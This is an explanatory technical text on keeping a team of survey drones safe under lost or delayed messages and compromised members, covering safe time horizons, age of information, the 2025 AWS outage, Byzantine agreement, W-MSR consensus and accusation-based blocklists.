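Hovering keeps the drone safe for only two more seconds, because agent 5 could still fly into it. Stopping is a safe response to silence only if the other agents can detect and avoid an agent that has stopped.

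### A time limit with every command

*Safe Open-Loop Strategies for Handling Intermittent Communications in Multi-Robot Systems* (Mayya and Egerstedt, 2017) turns this calculation into a rule for robots that receive commands from a central computer. The paper uses the Robotarium, a set of robots at Georgia Tech that researchers can use remotely. These robots used to stop whenever a command failed to arrive, so an unreliable link made them start and stop abruptly.

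Under the new rule, the computer sends each robot a velocity and a "safe time horizon", which is how long the robot may keep repeating that velocity without a new message. To find the horizon, the computer traces the straight line or circle the robot would follow and calculates how each neighbour's reachable region would grow. The horizon ends when the path first touches one of these regions, or at a fixed maximum. Wheeled robots can't move sideways, which gives their regions an awkward shape, so the computer encloses each region in an ellipse. This makes the check faster and can only shorten the horizon.

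Until the horizon ends, the silent robot stays outside every place that a neighbour could have reached, so it can't collide with one. It then stops, and the proof assumes that the computer steers the robots still in contact around any stationary robot. The proof also treats robots as points, so a designer has to add room for their bodies.

Mayya and Egerstedt tested the rule on four robots patrolling a U-shaped corridor. One robot lost contact 9 seconds into the test and kept moving until it stopped at second 14. In a later, shorter failure, contact returned before the horizon ended, so the robot did not have to stop.

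### Late messages and lost messages

Drones without a central computer to coordinate them have to check their plans against each other's. *Robust MADER* (Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues, 2023) proves that they can avoid collisions this way even if messages arrive late, provided that none get lost and the designer knows the longest possible delay.

1. A drone keeps flying its current path while it calculates a new one.
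2. It broadcasts the new path as a proposal.
3. It waits for at least the longest possible delay and checks the proposal against every path that arrives.
4. If it finds a conflict, it drops the proposal and stays on its current path. Otherwise it switches to the new path and announces the change.

Suppose the longest delay is 0.5 seconds, and agent 5 broadcasts a proposal 0.2 seconds after agent 4 does. Agent 4's proposal reaches agent 5 at most 0.3 seconds into agent 5's wait, so agent 5 detects any conflict before it switches. Whichever agent proposes later always learns of the earlier proposal in time. But if agent 4's message were lost, agent 5 would finish its wait and switch to a path that might cross agent 4's.

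In simulations, ten drones swapped places across a circle with 300 milliseconds of added delay. They avoided collisions in all 100 runs, compared with 70% of runs for an older version without the wait. But the wait slowed the drones down, raising the average stop time from 2.5 to 9.7 seconds in one-minute tests with six real drones. In the hardware tests, the drones waited 50 milliseconds, which was shorter than the actual delay about a quarter of the time. No drones collided, but the proof didn't apply at those moments.

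When messages can be lost, a designer can usually make a failure unlikely but not impossible. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, tested a way to reduce the risk of collisions with eight drones outdoors. Each drone repeatedly calculated a box containing its possible positions over the next 4 seconds, allowing for GPS error, and broadcast it with an expiry time. A drone that received an unexpired box overlapping its own took avoiding action. Each cycle took about half a second, most of it spent broadcasting.

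Suppose 60% of messages arrive. If losses are independent, which is doubtful near the ridge, the chance that five broadcasts all fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But five broadcasts take about 2.5 seconds, which is too long for two drones that could meet in two seconds. Even a failure rate of about 1% gives a 64% chance that, over 100 encounters, at least one pair never exchanges a warning.

The eight drones avoided all collisions in six swarm flights, but six flights are too few to measure the rate of a rare failure. If a drone receives no box, it detects no overlap and keeps flying, whereas a Robotarium robot that receives no command eventually stops.

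Worst-case regions soon become too large to be useful. At 2 metres per second, agent 5 could be anywhere within 120 metres of its last known position after a minute, and a drone that avoided the whole area would get little done. Agents can instead predict where a teammate probably is. Ballotta and Talak (2024), in *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, found that learned controllers became much less safe when their training ignored delay. Safety improved significantly in simulation when each robot estimated its neighbours' current positions from the content and age of their messages.

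However, a guarantee that relies on a prediction fails if the prediction is wrong. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) describes a filter that allows a group of robots to move only if the move is safe for every position that robots in other groups could reach next. If it finds no such move, the whole group waits. This provably prevents collisions between groups at the next step when the filter has the other robots' actual positions. When messages are lost, the filter uses predicted positions instead, so its safety depends on how accurate they are.

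### Age of information

Communications engineers measure staleness with the age of information. If the newest report an agent has received was created at time u(t), its age at time t is

Δ(t) = t − u(t).

Suppose agent 5 reports its position at noon and agent 4 receives the report two seconds later. The report is then two seconds old, and its age keeps growing until a newer report arrives. Age therefore includes both the transmission delay and the time since the last delivery.

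Sending reports more often can make them older on arrival. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, give a formula for reports that are created at random moments and wait in a queue for a single link. If sending a report takes one second on average, with random variation, the average age in seconds is

1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of time that the link is busy. The average age is about 11 seconds when the link is busy 10% of the time, because reports are rare. It is also about 10 seconds at 90%, because reports wait in a long queue. The lowest value, about 3.5 seconds, comes at 53%, which leaves the link idle almost half the time.

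If a new report could interrupt and replace the one being sent, the average age at the 90% rate would fall to about 2 seconds. This suits position reports because agent 4 doesn't need an older position once it has a newer one. But if every report takes the same time to send, very frequent interruptions stop almost all reports from getting through.

Averages can also hide long gaps. If agent 5 reports every 10 seconds and its messages arrive instantly, the average age of its information is 5 seconds. If the gaps alternate between 1 and 19 seconds, the average gap is still 10 seconds, but the average age rises to about 9 seconds, and the maximum age, which matters most for collision avoidance, rises from 10 seconds to 19. *Information Latency* (2026), which applies the measure to economic decisions, makes the related point that neither average delay nor average update frequency is enough to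 judge an information system.

### Facts that change at different speeds

How long a report stays safe to act on depends on how quickly the thing it describes changes. If a flood rises a centimetre an hour, a depth reading is still accurate after ten minutes, but a report of a helicopter's position is useless by then. Yates and colleagues describe how designers allow for this by choosing a penalty that grows with a report's age at a rate suited to the source. For some systems the error in an estimate levels off as the last report gets older, while for unstable ones it grows exponentially.

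Some facts stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly. *The Age of Incorrect Information* (Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a monitor that believes a machine is at a normal temperature. While the belief is true, an old report does no harm. Once the machine overheats, the damage grows the longer the monitor remains wrong. The paper therefore proposes a measure that is zero while the monitor's belief is correct and otherwise counts the time since it was last correct.

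Suppose agent 6 learned at noon that cell 12 was unsurveyed, and agent 2 surveyed it at 12:30. At 12:40, agent 6's information is 40 minutes old but has been wrong for only 10. Agent 6 can't calculate how long it has been wrong, because it doesn't know about the survey. Agent 2 could, if it knew what agent 6 believed. In the model that Maatouk and colleagues studied, the sender knows what the receiver believes because acknowledgements always arrive immediately. Acknowledgements from across the ridge may arrive late or not at all, so agent 2 may not know what agent 6 believes.

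### Silence as a message

A team can reduce radio traffic through event-triggered messaging, in which agents report only significant changes. For example, agent 5 might announce its planned path and then send another message only if it strays more than a metre from it. Agent 4 can then no longer judge from age alone how wrong its information may be, because an old message may simply mean that agent 5 is still on its path. Yates and colleagues note that this can happen whenever a sender decides when to transmit by monitoring what it reports on.

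But agent 4 can draw that conclusion only if a report of a change would have reached it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that agent 5 has strayed. With a perfect link, silence means it hasn't strayed. If the link loses 40% of messages, silence lowers the chance from 10% to about 4%. If the ridge blocks every message, silence leaves the chance at 10%.

Agent 5 can make its silence more informative by sending heartbeats that include the number of its latest report. If agent 4 receives a heartbeat numbered 8 but has only seven reports, it knows that it missed one. If the heartbeats stop, agent 4 should no longer assume that agent 5 is on its path and should use the growing reachable region. Heartbeats add back some of the traffic that the method was meant to save, so the team should send them only as often as the risk requires.

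### The gap between checking and acting

The same problem can occur in software, where nothing moves. A program may check that a condition holds, get delayed, and act after the condition has changed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

The Amazon outage of October 2025 began when a program acted on an out-of-date check. According to AWS, three copies of the program ran independently in separate data-centre zones. One copy was slow because it had to retry several updates. By the time it reached the service's main address, its check that its plan was newer than the installed one was out of date. Another copy had just installed a newer plan there and was starting to clean up old ones. The slow copy replaced the newer plan with its old one, which the clean-up then deleted while it was in use.

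Amazon had protected each replacement with a transaction, an operation that takes effect completely or not at all. This kept two copies of the program from mixing their plans at one address, but an old plan could still replace a new one. The deletion also prevented any copy from installing a later plan, so the program couldn't correct the error.

Checking again just before each replacement would have made the error less likely, but another copy could still have acted between the check and the replacement. To prevent this, the system that stores the plan has to check which plan is newer and make the replacement in one indivisible step. It would then have rejected the old plan. The clean-up needed a similar check that no address was still using the plan it was about to delete. Amazon switched off the programs that produce and install these plans in all its regions, and said it would fix the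 timing error and add protections against incorrect plans before restarting the programs.

The database failure also crippled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Within Amazon, the programs that manage physical servers hold a lease on each one, which expires unless they renew it. While the database was down, these leases gradually ran out. Servers already in use kept running, but customers couldn't start new ones. When the database came back, the programs had so many leases to re-establish that their attempts timed out, and the retries lengthened the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the programs, and restoring all the leases took about three hours.

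When a drone team reconnects after a partition, every agent may try to renew its permissions at once. The time limits on those permissions therefore have to allow for a busy network.

### Plans from a language model

A language model takes time to produce a plan, and the situation may change before the agents finish carrying it out. *SyncPlan* is designed to avoid both slow replanning and stale plans. A language model writes a list of actions for every agent in a single call. The list can include waits, such as "wait until agent 4 has finished step 3" or "wait until the pot is full", and an ordinary program can check whether these conditions are met. The program also requests a new plan if it detects a circle of agents waiting for each other.

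A small neural network, the Plan Staleness Detector, checks the remaining plan at every frame of the game. Its inputs are the objects and characters involved in the unfinished steps, their current state and how they have changed over the last three frames. If it estimates a high enough probability that the plan no longer fits, the language model writes a new one. In tests, the detector caught 99% of the changes that made a plan stale, but about 27% of its alarms were false. This is a sensible balance if replanning needlessly does less harm than continuing with a bad plan.

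The researchers tested *SyncPlan* in *Overcooked*, where two agents cook together, and *Honor of Kings*, where up to five try to eliminate an enemy. In *Overcooked* they also staged disruptions, such as making an agent drop what it was carrying. The fully trained version completed these shares of its tasks:

| When the model replans | *Overcooked*, undisturbed | *Overcooked*, disrupted | *Honor of Kings* |
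|---|---|---|---|
| When the detector raises an alarm | 96.0% | 94.1% | 86.3% |
| Without the detector | 96.0% | 82.3% | 71.4% |
| At fixed intervals (better of two rates) | 29.4% | 23.5% | 77.1% |

The detector made no difference when nothing disturbed the plan. Replanning at fixed intervals did badly in *Overcooked*, which the researchers attribute to new plans interrupting half-finished ones. Results varied considerably between trials, so the exact size of the detector's benefit is uncertain.

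*SyncPlan* reports a lead of 17.6 percentage points over the best rival in *Honor of Kings*. That figure uses the rival's score of 68.7%, but the same rival scored 71.4% with a different language model. Most of the lead comes from training. When both methods used the same untrained model, *SyncPlan* was ahead by only 3 to 3.4 points.

*SyncPlan* also has an advantage over the survey team, because its coordinator and detector have access to the current state of the game. It handles plans that go stale when the world changes, but its tests didn't include lost messages. In the valley, a detector on the operator's side would have no current data about agents 5, 6 and 7. Each drone could carry its own detector, but that detector would only detect changes within range of the drone's sensors.

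### Waiting, re-checking and undoing

Suppose agent 6 is behind the ridge with an old order to descend. It could hover until the operator confirms the order. This prevents a mistaken descent, but it uses up the battery, and confirmation may never come. Waiting can also deadlock a whole group if each agent waits for another. *SyncPlan* checks for such deadlocks, and Kondo and colleagues saw a few among their drones.

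Agent 6 could instead check again just before it acts. This takes little time, but it works only for facts agent 6 can observe for itself. Its camera may show a helicopter, but it can't show that the operator has withdrawn the order for some other reason. Agent 6 also can't combine the check and the action in one indivisible step, as a database can. If the descent takes 20 seconds, a helicopter may appear halfway through, so agent 6 has to keep checking on the way down.

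A third approach is to make the action easy to undo. Agent 6 could descend in stages and keep enough height and battery power to climb away. Similarly, software can mark old data for later deletion. If Amazon's clean-up had done this, an outdated plan would have stayed in force, which would probably have caused less harm than an empty one. But this helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and it can't reverse a collision.

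Agent 6 can combine these methods. It can fly to the cell at a safe height without confirmation, since it can easily turn back. Before descending, it can check that the order hasn't expired and look for other aircraft. If it can't see clearly, it should stay high, because a crash is worse than a missed measurement.

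## How many compromised agents can a group withstand?

Expiry times and safe distances protect the survey team from outdated reports, but not from false ones, such as agent 7 reporting dry ground where the water is deep. Even if two of the seven agents lie, the other five can agree exactly on what every agent reported, as long as messages get through. If the team needs only a common estimate, a modified form of averaging can keep the lying agents from shifting it arbitrarily far.

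### Three agents and one liar

Agents 5, 6 and 7 are behind the ridge, and one of them may be lying. They want to compile a list of what each has measured. All honest agents must end up with the same list, which must contain every honest agent's true reading but can contain anything for a liar. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that three agents can't guarantee this.

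Suppose agent 6 is the liar. Agent 7 reports dry ground, but agent 6 tells agent 5 that agent 7 said "deep". Agent 5 must still record "dry", because agent 7 is honest. Now suppose agent 5 is the liar instead. Agent 7 honestly reports deep water, but agent 5 tells agent 6 that agent 7 said "dry". Agent 6 must still record "deep".

Finally, suppose agent 7 is the liar and tells agent 5 "dry" and agent 6 "deep". When agents 5 and 6 compare notes, each has heard exactly what it heard when the other was lying. Agent 5 therefore records "dry" and agent 6 records "deep", so the two honest agents have different lists.

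More messages don't help, because a liar can always send what an honest agent would have sent in one of the other situations. Lamport and colleagues retell this argument with generals. They warn that informal reasoning about such algorithms often leads to errors, and they refer readers to the 1980 proof, which covers any number of message rounds.

The result for three agents also sets the limit for larger groups. If six agents could tolerate two liars, three computers could each run two of the agents' programs and tolerate one compromised computer, because it would control only two agents. The three-agent result rules this out, so six agents cannot tolerate two liars. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f liars, which means four agents for one liar, seven for two and ten for three.

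### How seven agents can outvote two liars

Pease and colleagues also proved that 3f + 1 agents are enough to withstand f liars. With four agents, one of them a liar, the agents first send each other their readings and then pass on what they heard. Each agent then has three reports of every teammate's reading, one direct and two second-hand, and records the majority.

Suppose agent 4 is the liar and tells agent 1 "dry" but agents 2 and 3 "deep". After the second round, all three honest agents have one report of "dry" and two of "deep", so they all record "deep". If agent 4 instead lies about agent 3's reading, the two honest reports outvote the false one.

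Tolerating two liars requires three rounds of messages. Under the procedure that Lamport and colleagues describe, seven agents send 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages to agree on a single reading, and 1,092 to agree on all seven. Once the honest agents have the same list of readings, they can apply any rule to it, such as a majority vote on where to go next. The liars can then change the result only if the five honest agents are split three to two.

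The procedure assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that an agent can tell when an expected message is missing. In the valley, the ridge blocks messages, and an agent may not be able to tell a missing message from a late one.

### What signatures change

The proof for three agents relies on agent 6 being able to misquote agent 7, which digital signatures prevent. Each agent signs its message with a code that only it can produce but every teammate can check. A liar can still withhold a message or lie about its own reading, but it can't alter another agent's message.

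If agent 7 sends a signed "dry" to agent 5 and a signed "deep" to agent 6, agents 5 and 6 forward those messages to each other. Both then hold two contradictory statements signed by agent 7, so both record that agent 7 has given no valid reading. Pease and colleagues proved that with signatures, a group of any size can agree on the list of readings, however many of its members lie.

Lamport's later note on the paper gives a minimum of 2f + 1 agents to withstand f liars when messages are signed. At that size, honest agents outnumber liars, so false reports alone can't form a majority. If three of four agents were liars, all four could agree on a list of reports and most of the list could still be false.

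Signatures also don't prevent messages from being lost or delayed. The proof assumes a network that never fails and has negligible delay, so that an agent can collect every signed statement before it decides. Agent 5, behind the ridge, may have to decide before it learns that agent 7 signed a different statement for agent 4.

### Why both sides of the ridge have to wait

When all agents are honest, four approvals out of seven are enough for a joint decision, because any two groups of four share at least one member. But if agent 7 is compromised, it can approve one decision with agents 1, 2 and 3 and a conflicting one with agents 4, 5 and 6. To prevent this, any two groups large enough to approve a decision must share more members than the number of agents that could be compromised.

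Two groups of *q* agents out of *n* share at least 2q − n members. To include an honest agent despite f liars, the overlap must be larger than f, so

q > (n + f) / 2.

If two of seven agents are liars, *q* must be more than 4.5, so at least five agents must approve a decision. Any two groups of five share at least three agents, and at least one of those three is honest and won't approve two conflicting decisions. Pease and colleagues use the same overlap in their proof.

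The group must also be able to decide when both liars stay silent, so the quorum can't be larger than five. With six agents, a quorum would still need five members, but only four would be sure to respond. Signatures don't lower these numbers, because agent 7 can sign both approvals and neither side sees the other's copy until they regain contact.

When the ridge splits the team into four and three, neither side has a quorum. Even if the designer allows for only one liar, *q* must be more than 4, so the quorum is still five. The team would need 13 agents to be sure of making joint decisions with three honest agents out of reach and two liars silent. Its quorum would then be eight, which is the number of agents that could still respond.

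### Averaging without the extremes

In linear consensus, agents repeatedly average their values with their neighbours', and one agent that never changes its value can drag all the others towards it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a modification called Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, or W-MSR. The designer chooses a number F, the most liars that the group should tolerate. In each round, every honest agent does the following:

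1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the F largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It discards the F smallest of the values below its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose all seven agents can reach each other and F is 2. Agents 2 to 6 are honest and estimate that the flood has risen by 28, 36, 44, 52 and 60 centimetres. Agent 7 reports 0 and agent 1 reports 100.

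| Agent | Own value | Discards | Averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 0, 60, 100 | 28, 36, 44, 52 | 40 |
| 3 | 36 | 0, 28, 60, 100 | 36, 44, 52 | 44 |
| 4 | 44 | 0, 28, 60, 100 | 36, 44, 52 | 44 |
| 5 | 52 | 0, 28, 60, 100 | 36, 44, 52 | 44 |
| 6 | 60 | 0, 28, 100 | 36, 44, 52, 60 | 48 |

The spread of honest values falls from 32 centimetres to 8 in one round. The agents never work out who is lying, and they discard honest values along with false ones.

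A liar can't push an honest agent outside the range of the honest agents' values. A false value higher than every honest one must be among the F highest, because there are at most F liars, so every honest agent discards it. The same holds for values that are too low, so any false value an honest agent keeps falls between honest ones. LeBlanc and colleagues proved this for any communication graph.

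The lying agents can still shift the result within that range. If agents 1 and 7 both report 0, the honest agents discard both zeros, but they also discard more high honest values than low ones. They converge on 36 centimetres, although their average is 44. An operator wouldn't get the true average, but the error can't exceed the gap between the honest agents' highest and lowest values.

LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents and compromised the one with the most links. When the agents used ordinary averaging, the compromised agent prevented agreement and drove the others' values outside their starting range. When they used W-MSR with F set to 1, the others agreed on a value within that range.

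### When many links aren't enough

Staying in the honest range is a safety property, but the agents also need enough links of the right kind to converge. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight honest agents in two groups of four. Each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to exactly two agents in the other group. One group starts at 20 and the other at 60.

With F set to 2, an agent at 20 receives two values of 60 and discards both. An agent at 60 likewise discards the two values of 20 it receives, so no agent ever changes its value.

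This network is well connected by the usual measure, because splitting it takes the loss of five agents. If splitting a network takes the loss of at least 2F + 1 agents, some methods can overcome F liars that each tell all their neighbours the same thing. But those methods require agents to know about the network beyond their own neighbours, such as which separate routes a message could take, whereas W-MSR agents know only what their neighbours send.

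Such agents need a network with a property called r-robustness. A graph is r-robust if, for any two separate non-empty sets of agents, at least one set contains an agent with *r* or more neighbours outside its own set. The network in the example isn't 3-robust, because every agent in the two groups has only two neighbours outside its group. If an agent had a third, it would still have one outside value after discarding two, and would begin to move towards the other group.

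*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) describes this far stronger requirement as the tradeoff for using a method that agents can compute easily.

### Three conditions for seven agents

LeBlanc and colleagues considered two limits on the number of liars. One allows each honest agent at most F lying neighbours, so a large network could contain many liars in total. Under this limit, W-MSR works if the graph is (2F + 1)-robust. An agent with 2F + 1 neighbours outside its set may have F liars among them and may discard F of the honest values, but at least one honest value remains. 2F-robustness is not always enough, because for every F there is a 2F-robust network in which W-MSR fails.

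The other limit allows at most F liars in the whole group. If each liar sends the same value to all its neighbours, W-MSR works exactly when the graph is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. In such a graph, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping sets of agents, either every agent in one of the sets has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own set, or at least F + 1 agents across the two sets have that many. If only F agents had that many outside neighbours, all of them might be liars, and no honest agent in either set would receive enough outside values to change its own.

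Seven fully linked agents form a 4-robust graph, the most that seven agents can achieve. The conditions then give these limits:

| Method | Can a liar tell agents different things? | Liars tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement, unsigned | Yes | 2 |
| Exact agreement, signed | Yes | Any number |
| W-MSR, condition on each agent's neighbours | Yes | At least 1 |
| W-MSR, exact condition for the whole group | No | 3 |
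| W-MSR, exact condition for the whole group | Yes | 2 |

The condition on neighbours guarantees safety against only one liar, because 2F + 1 can't exceed 4. But when every agent is a neighbour of every other, a limit on liars per neighbourhood is the same as a limit on the whole group. The exact condition therefore applies too, and F + 1 can be as high as 4, which allows three liars. The condition on neighbours is cautious, so its lower figure doesn't mean that a second liar would defeat the method.

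In a group of seven agents, three liars can maintain a split that two cannot. Suppose three agents lie, two honest agents start at 20 and two start at 60. The liars report 20 to the agents at 20 and 60 to the agents at 60. With F set to 3, each honest agent hears only two values that differ from its own and discards both, so the honest agents never agree. If the liars have to send everyone the same value, they can't support both sides. With two liars and F set to 2, five agents are honest, so at least three of them are on one side. An agent on the other side discards two of their values and keeps at least one.

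When compromised agents can send different values to different neighbors, W-MSR needs 3F + 1 fully linked agents to tolerate F compromised ones, the same number that exact agreement needs without signatures. Lamport and colleagues found that approximate agreement doesn't lower the requirement in their problem either. More than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal, even if the loyal ones only have to attack within ten minutes of each other and close to the time a loyal commander orders.

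Radio broadcasts make it harder for a compromised agent to tell its neighbours different things, since everyone in range hears the same message. But agent 7 could send separately addressed messages, or report one value on one side of the ridge and another after crossing it. To rely on the higher limit, a designer has to rule out both.

### A partition or a few missing links

The seven agents are guaranteed to withstand three liars only if no messages are lost. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that for an odd number of agents, only the fully linked graph reaches the highest level of robustness, so losing one link in one direction removes the guarantee. With two liars that send everyone the same value, each agent can miss one neighbour's message per round and the group will still converge. Withstanding two such liars requires at least four neighbours per agent, or 14 links in total.

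A split into four and three is much worse. With F set to 2, each agent in the group of three hears only two others and discards any value that differs from its own, so the group stops moving towards agreement. In the group of four, one compromised agent reporting a very low value and another reporting a very high one can keep the two honest agents from agreeing. The honest agents' values stay within the original range, but the team doesn't reach a common estimate.

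LeBlanc and colleagues proved that the agents still converge if the graph is robust only in some rounds, as long as the time between those rounds is bounded. When they reran their 14-agent simulation with about half the links removed in nine of every ten rounds, the honest agents still agreed but took longer. *Sufficient and Necessary Condition for Resilient Consensus under Time-Varying Topologies* (Wen, Lv and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact condition for changing graphs, a joint form of (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness.

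### Remembering values between meetings

If agents meet in pairs, plain W-MSR fails even with F set to 1, because each agent hears one value at a time and discards it. Saldaña, Prorok and colleagues (2017) solve this in *Resilient Consensus for Time-Varying Networks of Dynamic Agents* by having each agent store the latest value from every neighbour it has met in the past T steps. At each step, the agent applies W-MSR to the stored values as though they had all just arrived.

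The links then need to be robust only when combined over time. Saldaña and colleagues proved that the honest agents converge on a value within the range of their starting values if the links combined over every window of length T form a (2F + 1)-robust graph.

In simulations of this method, 16 robots patrolled a circle and had to agree on its radius. They regularly regrouped into different clusters of four, so at any moment a robot had either three neighbours or none. Over a full cycle of 120 time steps, each robot met the three nearest on either side, which made the pooled graph 3-robust. One compromised robot kept reporting a value that rose and fell. With ordinary averaging on a fixed ring, it prevented agreement, but with the new method the other 15 converged. The compromised robot sent false values but still joined its cluster on time. If it had stayed away, the pooled graph would have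 had fewer links than the proof requires.

In the valley, agents have to meet a variety of other agents, as well as meet often. If agents 4 and 5 are the only ones that meet across the ridge, the pooled graph has one link between the two sides, however often they meet. To tolerate one liar under this theorem, at least one agent would have to meet three agents from the other side within each window. The theorem can't guarantee that seven agents will withstand two liars, because that requires a 5-robust graph, which has at least nine agents.

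Memory also slows agreement. Let D be the spread of the honest agents' values over the past T steps, N the number of honest agents and α the smallest weight that an agent gives any value it keeps. The proof guarantees that

D(t + N(T + 1)) ≤ (1 − ½·α^(N(T+1)+T)) · D(t − T).

With five honest agents, lengthening the window from three steps to six raises the exponent from 23 to 41. If α is 0.2, the guaranteed reduction becomes about four trillion times smaller. This is a worst-case bound, and real groups should converge much faster. Agents may also average in values that are T steps old, which does little harm if they want to agree on a fixed radius but more if they are tracking a rising flood.

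### Keeping a moving team robust

To keep a team robust, a planner has to measure how robust it is. A computer can do this for seven agents by checking all 966 pairs of non-overlapping sets of agents, but 20 agents form about 1.7 billion such pairs. Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues note in *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for every large network.

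They avoid the check by using a pattern of links that is always robust. Each robot is responsible for the area closer to it than to any other robot, and has a link to every robot whose area borders its own. They prove that for three or more robots, this pattern lets W-MSR withstand one liar. If each robot also has links to its neighbours' neighbours, a team of at least five can withstand two. Both results assume that liars send everyone the same value. Many teams already divide work this way, but robots with bordering areas also have to be able to reach each other by radio, which the ridge may prevent.

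Lee and Panagou use a simpler test in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025). The honest robots in a team of *n* will agree despite F liars of this kind if each honest robot always has at least F + ⌊n/2⌋ neighbours (⌊n/2⌋ is half of *n*, rounded down). The smaller of any two separate sets has at most ⌊n/2⌋ members, so a robot in it has at most ⌊n/2⌋ − 1 neighbours inside the set and at least F + 1 outside.

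Each robot can count its own neighbours, so no robot needs a map of the whole network. In Lee and Panagou's method, a robot follows its intended path, changing its velocity only as much as it must to keep enough neighbours and avoid collisions. It bases these changes on its neighbours' positions and their reports of how well connected they are.

In the simulations, 11 robots, two of them malicious, tried to leave in four different directions. Each honest robot needed seven neighbours within three metres. The robots stopped spreading out in time to keep these connections, and the honest ones reached agreement. When the malicious robots understated how well connected they were, the team stayed closer together. When they overstated it, the team spread out more and one malicious robot fell below seven neighbours, but the honest robots still agreed. The proof covers false reports that are wrong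 by a constant amount, and it assumes malicious robots follow the method's movement rules.

In a team of seven with two compromised agents, each honest agent would need five of the six others as neighbours. When the ridge separates four agents from three, no agent has more than three neighbours. To keep this guarantee, the whole team would have to stay on one side of the ridge and give up surveying both sides at once.

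### Choosing F

A designer has to choose F without knowing how many agents are compromised. If F is too high, agents discard so much honest information that they may never agree, as in the example with eight agents and no liars.

Extra links can do harm if F is too low. Saulnier and colleagues simulated 100 robots with F set to 1, even though two were non-cooperative. When only bordering robots were linked, the honest robots still agreed on a safe value, probably because none of them had both non-cooperative robots as neighbours. When robots were also linked to their neighbours' neighbours, the honest robots converged towards the value of one non-cooperative robot.

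### A lone witness

W-MSR treats an honest agent with unusual information the same way as a liar. Suppose six of seven agents estimate that the water has risen by 40 centimetres, while the seventh, agent 6, correctly reports 200 because a dam has failed near it. With F set to 2, the other six discard agent 6's value. Agent 6 discards two of their six values and averages the other four with its own, which gives 72. After two more rounds its estimate is about 41, and the evidence of the dam failure has almost disappeared.

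The others would have kept the report of 200 if three agents had measured it, because they could have discarded only two of the three reports. The same requirement applies to methods other than averaging. If two agents may be lying, it takes three matching reports to guarantee that at least one is honest. But agent 6, behind the ridge, may be the only agent that can see the dam, in which case no other agent can confirm its report.

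The team should therefore send such warnings separately from the values it averages. It can then send another drone to look after a single report, even if that report isn't enough to change the common estimate. If the second drone finds no damage, the team has evidence against agent 6, which an accusation protocol can use to decide whether to exclude that agent.

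## How do robot swarms identify and exclude compromised members?

If agent 6 reports that a dam has failed and agent 2 checks and reports it intact, the other five agents know only that the two disagree, and either could be lying. To exclude the liar, they need a rule for resolving such disagreements. Researchers have based these rules on signed accusations, the physics of radio signals, and shared records that penalize false reports.

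### Pairing accusers with the accused

*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel et al., 2023) presents the Decentralized Blocklist Protocol. A robot that catches a teammate misbehaving broadcasts a signed accusation, and every honest robot passes it on. The protocol assumes that honest robots accuse only compromised ones, so if robot 2 accuses robot 6, at least one of them must be compromised. The other robots can't tell which, so they block both, ignoring their observations and no longer forwarding them.

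Each robot selects as many accusations as it can without any robot appearing in two of them, then blocks both the accuser and the accused in each selected accusation. Every selected accusation involves at least one compromised robot, so F compromised robots can get at most F honest ones blocked. If robot 7 accuses all six teammates, at most one of those accusations can be selected, and robot 7 is then blocked along with the teammate it accused. If robots instead blocked everyone involved in any accusation, robot 7 could silence the whole team.

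Wardega and colleagues illustrate this with seven robots, numbered 0 to 6, that are looking for a moving target. Robots 1 and 6 are compromised and broadcast false sightings. Robot 3 can see the real target, so it accuses both. Robot 0 travels to the place that robot 1 reported, finds nothing and accuses robot 1. Robot 5 does the same with robot 6. The four accusations allow at most two pairs, which the robots can choose in three ways:

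| Pairs | Blocked robots | Trusted robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 with 1, 3 with 6 | 0, 1, 3, 6 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 0 with 1, 5 with 6 | 0, 1, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 with 1, 5 with 6 | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 0, 2, 4 |

Every choice blocks both liars and two honest robots. All the robots run the same deterministic algorithm, so those with the same accusations make the same choice. In the paper's example, they choose the first row. This blocks robot 3, the only honest robot that has seen the target, so the swarm must wait until robot 2, 4 or 5 sees it too. Though blocked, robots 0 and 3 still move towards the target and forward observations from trusted robots.

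The pairing catches every liar only if enough honest robots are involved in the accusations. If robot 3 had been the only accuser, it could have been paired with robot 1 or robot 6 but not both, and the other liar would have stayed trusted. For any group of *k* compromised robots, at least *k* honest robots must have accused a member of the group or been accused by one. This is Hall's marriage condition. A liar's false accusations help satisfy it, because each one adds a possible pair that contains the liar.

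### Accusations that are certain to be true

One honest robot that wrongly accuses another can undermine the protocol, because the swarm may then block those two and leave a liar free. Wardega and colleagues leave mistaken accusations to future work. For the target search, they wrote rules that trigger an accusation only when a report can't be true. One of them applies when a robot sees no target although

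distance to the reported position < r − d·Δt,

where r is how far the robot can see, d is the target's top speed and Δt is the age of the report.

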